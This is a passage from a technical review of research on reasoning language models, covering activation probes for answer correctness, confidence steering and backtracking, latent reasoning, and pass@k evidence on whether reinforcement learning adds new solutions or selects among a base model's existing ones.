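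The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Most of the probes scored above 0.7, and the one for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model exceeded 0.9 on the AIME. For the 8-billion-parameter R1 model, probes scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. A probe trained on this model's GSM8K answers scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, so it had not learned a general marker of correctness.

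Zhang and colleagues also probed the 8-billion-parameter model before it reached an answer, which is closer to what guided search requires. On MATH, the probe predicted whether the coming answer would be right with 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway through and 79% at its best. Always predicting "right" would have been about 77% accurate, because that share of the answers was right, so the rise in accuracy towards the answer is more informative than the levels.

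A probe may also detect only that a problem is easy. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) probed nine models to identify chains that end in a wrong answer. In the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, the AUROC was 0.69 after the first step and 0.85 after the whole chain. To test whether the probes detected more than difficulty, they then compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. In three of four ordinary language models, the probe gave the wrong chains clearly higher error scores. In the R1 model, the difference was slightly in the other direction and not statistically significant, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong chains. The signal in that model may therefore reflect the problem's difficulty more than the quality of the chain.

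### Unused information about errors

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop the 8-billion-parameter R1 model at the first answer that seemed likely enough to be right. With a threshold of 90%, this cut tokens on MATH by 19% and left accuracy at 88.6%. With a threshold of 85%, it cut tokens by 24% and accuracy was 88.2%. The activations therefore contained information about when to stop that the model did not fully use. The model could have used that information for something else, such as dropping a bad approach before reaching an answer.

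In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to this study. The early-stopping test limited chains to 10,000 tokens, but when Nwadike and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on the 2025 AIME, 57% of its chains were longer than that. The MATH problems were also public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers.

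A model's activations can also reflect an error that the model doesn't correct. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers planted errors in the text that five models were reasoning from. A probe detected the errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but its score did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer.

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their probe to improve two ordinary Qwen models. Removing the error direction from the activations changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. The probe was also poor at filtering attempts. When it chose among 12 attempts by the smaller model, accuracy was 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the attempts was right 88% of the time. Yuan and colleagues did not report these tests for the R1 model.

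Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with 3 million parameters on records of backtracking search in a six-number version of CountDown. In this task, the evaluation that guided search needs is exactly defined, because at each point the target either can or cannot still be reached by legal moves. Probes of the model's activations could detect reachability, and by the end of a chain they predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94.

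The labels may contain errors. In one example, the paper describes the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50/10) = 425.

Steering towards correctness gave no consistent benefit in this model. In one series of tests on 256 problems, no setting corrected more than five wrong answers, and the settings that corrected five also made three or four right answers wrong. Steering did change the length of the reasoning chains and how often the model backtracked.

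These failures are only weak evidence that models ignore their internal evaluations. Changing a model's verdict on a step should affect whether it continues, stops or goes back, but it should not improve the calculation itself, because detecting a wrong step does not provide the right one. Artificially raising a model's confidence could even lower its accuracy by preventing it from correcting real mistakes.

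### Turning backtracking up and down

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) changed this kind of verdict and measured the effect on backtracking. They had three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each answer they stated in their reasoning chains. To get a confidence direction, they subtracted the average activations for 100 low ratings from the average for 100 high ratings.

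They then left out the rating question and steered the model at the end of a stated answer. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability that the next word was "Wait", "But" or a similar word.

| Model | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −22 | +36 |
| Qwen3 | −22 | +42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | −34 | +40 |

When Cheng and colleagues kept raising the models' confidence after an answer in the middle of a reasoning chain, the models went on to give about four fewer answers and write 1,323 fewer tokens on average. Lowering confidence added nearly five answers and 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little.

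They also computed a direction from the difference between answers after which the model stopped and those after which it continued. This direction controlled backtracking equally well but hardly affected stated confidence, as would be expected if confidence influences the decision to backtrack and not the other way round.

Steering can push a model harder than its own activations normally do, so Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the models naturally use the direction this much. In chains without steering, activations further along the confidence direction correlated with stopping in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), but not in the R1 model.

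Most of the backtracking in this experiment was rechecking, which agrees with what Kang and colleagues found in transcripts. Between 84% and 89% of the chains contained only one distinct answer, which appeared about five to nine times. A check on a finished answer that determines whether to stop is compatible with both filtering and guided search.

Cheng and colleagues also steered models toward slightly higher confidence from the first token, which affects their reasoning before they reach any answer. Chains became 8% to 20% shorter, and Olmo 3's accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell only to 79.2%. They suggest that early overconfidence prevents useful backtracking, which would be evidence of guided search. But the drop to 75.8% amounts to about six chains in 120, and in the R1 model delayed steering lowered accuracy more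 than immediate steering did.

A more direct test would lower the model's confidence partway through an approach, before it has stated an answer. The test would then record whether the model starts over or returns to the step before an error, as in the theory of Wolf and colleagues.

### A direction already present in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether training on R1's chains of thought created the mechanism for backtracking or built on something already in the base model. They compared the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the R1 model that DeepSeek made from it.

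The researchers collected 300 reasoning chains from the R1 model, had GPT-4o mark where the R1 model backtracked, and ran both models on the same text. For each model, they averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, which is usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

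Adding either direction to the R1 model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either to the base model did not. The base model's direction also did not directly raise the probability of these words, so it seems to represent something more abstract. Ward and colleagues conclude that the model learned in training to respond in a new way to a representation it already had. They do not establish what it represents, but if it is something like doubt, the base model was already making a kind of evaluation and learned in training to act on the result.

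The direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active in much of the text where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. The measure counts words, whether or not the model returns to an earlier step. The experiment also covers only one pair of models.

### Progress towards a solution

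A search also benefits from an estimate of how close it is to a solution. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided the chains of thought of three small reasoning models into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from, given the hidden state at that token. Accuracy was between 27% and 36%, depending on the model and layer, compared with 10% for guessing. It fell to between 13% and 25% on chains longer than those used in training.

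This measure of progress is the number of tokens so far divided by the final length. A chain halfway through 10,000 tokens of unproductive work counts as 50% complete. As Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, a probe could do well by detecting the token's position and the typical length of a chain. The result therefore does not show that the models track how close they are to solving the problem.

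*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar estimate for external guided search. At each paragraph break, the program considers several opening words for the next step, such as "Wait", "So" and "Then". It uses the model's hidden states to estimate how suitable each word is and how far the chain would have progressed, and adds the two estimates to score the word. It then picks a word at random, favouring high scores. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model and by 3.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter one, and chains became about 22% shorter.

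The hidden states therefore contained information that a program could use, but the gain doesn't show that the models use it themselves. The program learned which opening words to prefer by imitating a larger model, and some of the accuracy may have come from that imitation. Ling and colleagues also limited chains to 4,096 tokens, and shorter chains are more likely to finish within that limit.

### Models that reason without written steps

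Some experimental models reason by repeatedly updating their hidden state instead of writing out steps, a method called latent reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same four layers many times. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, it can turn the state after any pass into answer probabilities, which let Cui and Ye track its leading answer over 30 passes.

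Cui and Ye used 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in 25 orders. The options usually had nearly equal probabilities at first, then one took the lead and either extended it or lost it to another. When the model was asked how to classify starfish, for example, "fish" led at first and "echinoderm" led later. Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, and then a different option did the same and became the final answer.

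The model reversed its choice in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. A third is a fairer chance baseline for this figure than the 25% the paper uses, because all the abandoned options in its table are among the three wrong ones. The new answer was right 52% of the time. The model took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question.

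The reversals resemble backtracking, but they do not establish that the model evaluated and rejected its first answer. A single calculation could produce the same pattern by favouring a word association early and the right fact later. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the hidden state and see whether the reversal disappears. Later changes of answer do not always help. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on a graph task, later steps corrected the leading candidate in 16.1% of cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 15.6%.

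Cheng and Zhang (2026) changed hidden states in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*. They trained five variants of a small four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems. Each problem lists one-way links between points, and the task is to identify which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point.

| Variant | What it does before answering | Main basis of its answers |
|---|---|---|
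| Direct | Nothing | Number of links into each candidate |
| Pause token | Processes six identical blank tokens | Number of links into each candidate |
| Chain of thought | Writes out a path | Link counts of the first points after the start |
| Full latent | Updates a hidden state over six steps | Partly a forward search |
| Bottleneck latent | Does the same, then answers from those six states alone | A forward search |

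In the training problems, the shortest path to the right candidate had three to six links. On new problems in that range, both latent variants were nearly perfect and the chain-of-thought variant also did well. On problems with paths of seven to twelve links, the latent variants were the most accurate and the chain-of-thought variant was the least accurate.

Cheng and Zhang traced the failures to shortcuts in the training problems. Correct candidates tended to have fewer incoming links than wrong ones, and the first point on the correct path tended to have a typical pattern of links. When they altered these link counts without changing the correct answer, the non-latent variants often changed their answers, while the latent variants were much less affected.

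To find out what the latent variants did instead, researchers made pairs of problems that differed only in two swapped links, which reversed the right answer. They copied the hidden state at one step from the second problem into the first and checked whether the answer changed. In the bottleneck variant, copying an early state changed the answer if the swapped links were near the start, but if the links were further away, only copying a later state changed it. The hidden state therefore carries forward information about which points the model has reached.

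The search uses a small part of the network. Cheng and Zhang disabled components one at a time and kept eight of the 20 that update the hidden state. On new problems, the reduced model chose the same candidate as the full model 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% when they kept eight random components. One component looks up links that start at points already reached and retrieves the points they lead to, and others add those points to the hidden state. Six steps were enough for paths of up to twelve links, so one step can follow more than one link.

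Cheng and Zhang call this a search, but it follows all the branches together and doesn't drop the ones that look unpromising. It is therefore serial computation, like the breadth-first search in the theorem on graph connectivity.

The chain-of-thought variant's poor result is also weak evidence about deployed reasoning models. Like the weakest model of Mirtaheri and colleagues, the variant was trained only on shortest paths, so it saw no dead ends or backtracking. It also had no reinforcement learning.

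## Whether reasoning training adds solutions or selects among old ones

Ward and colleagues traced part of the backtracking in an R1 model to a direction that its base model already had. The base model may also already be able to produce whole solutions that reasoning training seems to add. Even without that training, a base model occasionally writes a correct solution to a hard problem. If reinforcement learning only makes such solutions more common, the gain in accuracy resembles filtering, except that the selection happens during training and its result is stored in the model's weights.

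Researchers test whether reasoning training adds solutions or selects among old ones by comparing the pass@k of a base model with that of its trained version as k grows. If the base model catches up after enough attempts, its samples probably already included the solutions that training made common. If the trained model stays ahead at every k, training may have added new solutions.

### How the curves can cross

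Suppose a base model has a pass rate of 0.02 on every problem in a test. After training, its pass rate is 0.6 on 80% of the problems and zero on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 4 | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is 24 times as accurate as the base model, but the base model overtakes it at 80 attempts. Extra attempts soon stop helping the trained model much because it solves a problem within a few attempts or not at all.

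Sampling cannot establish that a pass rate is exactly zero. If the trained model's pass rate on the remaining problems were one in a thousand, its pass@256 would be about 85%, and it would solve nearly every problem with 10,000 attempts. A crossing therefore shows that solutions to some problems have become rarer, but they may not have disappeared. Similarly, the base model would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time on a problem with a pass rate of 0.2%.

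To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers usually draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three right answers among 1,024 attempts give an estimated pass@256 of 58%. When k equals n, a problem counts as fully solved if a single attempt has the right answer, so one lucky answer is enough.

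### Base models that catch up

The best-known comparison of base and trained models is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its mathematics experiments used base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions were produced directly from these base models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward. The tests ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, with up to 128 attempts per problem on some tests and 1,024 on others.

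The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming and visual mathematics problems.

They also compared which problems each model solved. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a published sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and the model it started from solved 23, including 19 of those 20.

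Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find correct solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones, and that it often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. They also tested DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model, which was trained on a stronger model's chains of thought, and it scored well above its base model at every k. Much of the research on transcripts and activations used models from this distilled family, so the conclusion about reinforcement learning does not carry over to those models.

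Their own controlled runs are less uniform than the conclusion suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms and tested it on 821 competition problems. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%. On 500 MATH problems, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model. A clear loss appeared only when they trained for longer with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero:

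| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between training steps 150 and 450, the model's score rose about three points with one attempt but fell more than four points with 256 attempts. Part of the drop occurred because the model's attempts became less varied, as in Qin and colleagues' experiment on CountDown. But raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, did not bring the trained models back up to the base model's score.

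Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's chains, because the chains have low perplexity under the base model, meaning that it assigns their tokens high probability on average. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, because the analysis covers only two AIME problems and perplexity averages over the whole text. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, changing one token's probability from near certainty to one in a thousand raises the perplexity by less than 1%. A chain could therefore have low perplexity even if it contained a decisive step that the base model would almost never take.

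### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A model can usually rule out most of the range, so its guesses should do better than that. At large k, the base model's score may therefore include many problems it cannot really solve.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning chains that led to right answers on the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, after they removed problems whose answers were easy to guess, the base model produced a valid chain for five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model did so for four of six.

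This judgment can be difficult. In one chain that the paper prints as correct, the base model is asked how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The final equation is sound, so this is more than a guess, but a strict marker would reject the working.

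Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each chain of reasoning several times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted the reasoning if at least one, most or all of the verdicts were favourable.

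The base model again caught up when only final answers counted. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which the base model could not have memorised because it appeared after the model's training data ended. Training made less difference on MATH and the AMC exam because the base model soon found valid solutions too. Training did not help on Minerva.

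This is good evidence that lucky or flawed chains inflate the base model's score on hard problems with short answers, but it depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and a trained model usually writes out more of its steps, so a judge that rejects terse but sound solutions would favour the trained model at every k. They checked some of the judge's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found the judge fairly reliable, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

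They also prove that rewarding right answers encourages correct reasoning, provided that correct chains of thought reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. Suppose 30% of a model's chains are correct, and that correct chains give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20%. Under GRPO, correct chains then get an average training signal of about +1.0, and flawed ones about −0.4. This explains how training strengthens correct reasoning that the model already produces, but not how the model could acquire a solution it never samples.

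Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests. The evidence from programming is mixed. Yue and colleagues found that models without reasoning training caught up with the trained ones. But Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, which Chen and colleagues trained in 2025. It kept its lead over its starting model on a newer programming test.

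### Problems gained and problems lost

In their 2025 work on ProRL, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve if it runs long enough. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of tasks. Wen and colleagues report that Liu, Diao and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning after long training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

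A single training run can both add solutions and select among old ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total fell despite the gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

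When the trained model solves problems that the base model failed in 256 attempts, some of the apparent gains could be luck. Checking this requires giving the base model a second set of 256 attempts. If its pass rate on a problem is 0.2%, it has a 40% chance of solving that problem in the second set, even after failing every attempt in the first.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses arise on problems the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a common wrong approach before a correct solution turns up. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no correct solution, so there are few chances for training to reinforce the right approach.

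Newer models still show the crossing. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sampled Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning, with 512 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. It scored only the final answers.

| Attempts | 4B, base | 4B, trained | 8B, base | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
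| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning enables the model to solve essentially no new problems. The fall in pass@64 is equivalent to one problem in thirty, which is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

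Training on tool-use tasks may be different. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the base model led on one group of these tasks with a single attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by 81% to 77% at 64 attempts. If training had only made existing solutions more common, the trained model's advantage should have been largest with one attempt and shrunk with more. The four-point lead is small, but the pattern is the reverse of the one in mathematics.

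The choice of training problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum chosen to suit the limits of the model's ability often improved accuracy at both small and large k. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave less stable results at 256 attempts. The loss of breadth therefore comes partly from how developers train models, and may not be inherent in reinforcement learning.

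### Better answers from a base model

If training mainly selects among a base model's solutions, a sampling program might be able to make the selection instead. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without further training or any check for correctness. Their method favours texts to which the base model assigns high probability. If p(x) is the probability of a complete text x, they aim to sample in proportion to

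p(x)^α, with α = 4.

A text twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model chooses approach A 40% of the time and always continues it in the same way. It chooses approach B the other 60% of the time and divides evenly among three continuations, so each complete text that uses B has a probability of 20%. Sharpening only the first choice makes the model choose B about 84% of the time. Sharpening the complete texts, as Karan and Du's target does, makes it choose A about 84% of the time, because A leads to the single most probable text.

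Calculating that target exactly would require going through every possible text, so they approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics:

- The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
- The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
- The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions and decides at random which to keep, favouring the more probable one.
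- After ten such rewrites, the model continues with the next block.

If the model drew its rewrites from its ordinary distribution, the program would accept a new version with probability

min(1, (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1)).

A version half as probable as the old one would then have a one in eight chance. Karan and Du draw rewrites at a lower temperature, which works better in practice, and adjust the formula to match.

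The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per question. They trained the GRPO model on MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Method | MATH | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

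On MATH, the sampling method came within four points of reinforcement learning and solved more problems when given several attempts. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, accounts for 19 points of the method's 25-point gain over the base model. The rewriting added about six points and used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to sample from the same target 7 to 40 times faster, with comparable accuracy.

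This is external guided search, because the program evaluates partial texts, discards some, and has the model continue from the rest. The evaluation is crude because it measures how probable a text is, not whether it is correct. The program also chooses where to rewrite at random instead of looking for errors. The filtering equivalent would be best-of-N with probability as the score. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Talwar and colleagues in which best-of-N recovered most of the gain from this kind of sampling, so much of the benefit may not require guidance.

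The method also did worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran it on Qwen3 models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH, it beat ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature by two to four points, while reinforcement learning gained 13 points on the same models. On the AIME, it did not consistently improve accuracy, and the 4-billion-parameter model more often repeated itself or failed to give an answer. Selecting texts to which a base model already assigns high probability therefore does not reproduce what reinforcement learning adds on these problems.

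### Changing a few tokens

Zhang and colleagues then looked for which token choices make the trained model more accurate. They ran the 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version side by side on the AIME problems. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. That is about 90% of the gain from using the trained model alone, which scored 19.3%. This fits the finding in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) that Karan and Du's target also differs from the base model mainly at a few clustered points where the base model is uncertain.

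Part of the gain came from the opening word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The rest came from later choices. When the program kept that opening word but used the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices helped beyond the benefit of sampling less randomly.

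The trained model wrote the reflective word "Wait" almost six times per chain, but when a program inserted "Wait" at set places in the base model's chains, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may make the model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong, which would be guidance, but they did not test this directly. In the successful chains they examined, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary content words, and pauses, openings and the prefix "Re" made up less than 3%. Most of the replacements may simply have been better steps or clearer wording.

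The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. A system can therefore use most of the choices that make the trained model accurate while losing less variety.

### Where a solution comes from and how the model reaches it

Even if a base model can already produce the solutions, it doesn't follow that the trained model filters candidates when it answers. That depends on what happens within the trained model's chain, which pass@k does not measure.

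In the ten-step problem, where one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, a base model with 4,096 attempts finds the solution 98% of the time, so the solution is clearly within its reach. Training could then produce any of these models:

| What the trained model does | Average number of steps written |
|---|---|
| Writes the correct steps directly | 10 |
| Checks each step and redoes the wrong ones | 20 |
| Writes complete attempts until one passes a check | 10,240 |

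All three models would solve the problem in a single chain, and comparing each with the base model would give the same result. Only the model in the last row filters candidate solutions when it answers. The model in the middle row reaches the solution by guided search, even though the base model could have reached it by luck.

Filtering during training can also teach a model to make better choices at every step. Suppose a developer keeps only successful chains and a model learns to reproduce their distribution exactly. The probability of each step then becomes

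p(step | work so far) × P(success | work so far and step) / P(success | work so far),

where all the probabilities on this line are the base model's. The model favours each step according to how much it raises the chance of success, which is what a perfect step verifier would estimate. In the ten-step problem, the model would always pick the right step. It would not be searching, because it would never try an alternative, but it would not be guessing and checking either.

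A solution the base model already produces may also contain a search. In the problem about the town's residents, the base model first calculated a negative number of people, wrote that there must be an error, and tried again. Its next attempt ended in a contradiction, and it changed its approach again before reaching 73. If reinforcement learning makes chains like this more common, it adds no new solutions by the pass@k test, but the trained model checks its work more often.

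Chain length gives some indication of whether a trained model is just stringing together the base model's guesses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 3,248 tokens per chain before training and 6,504 after it, so one trained chain was about as long as two base attempts. The base model's scores with one and four attempts imply that two attempts with a perfect check would solve between 14% and 16% of the problems. The trained model solved 19.8% with one chain and no outside check, so two base-model guesses in a row could not explain its accuracy. Better individual steps, guided search and longer calculations could all account for the difference.
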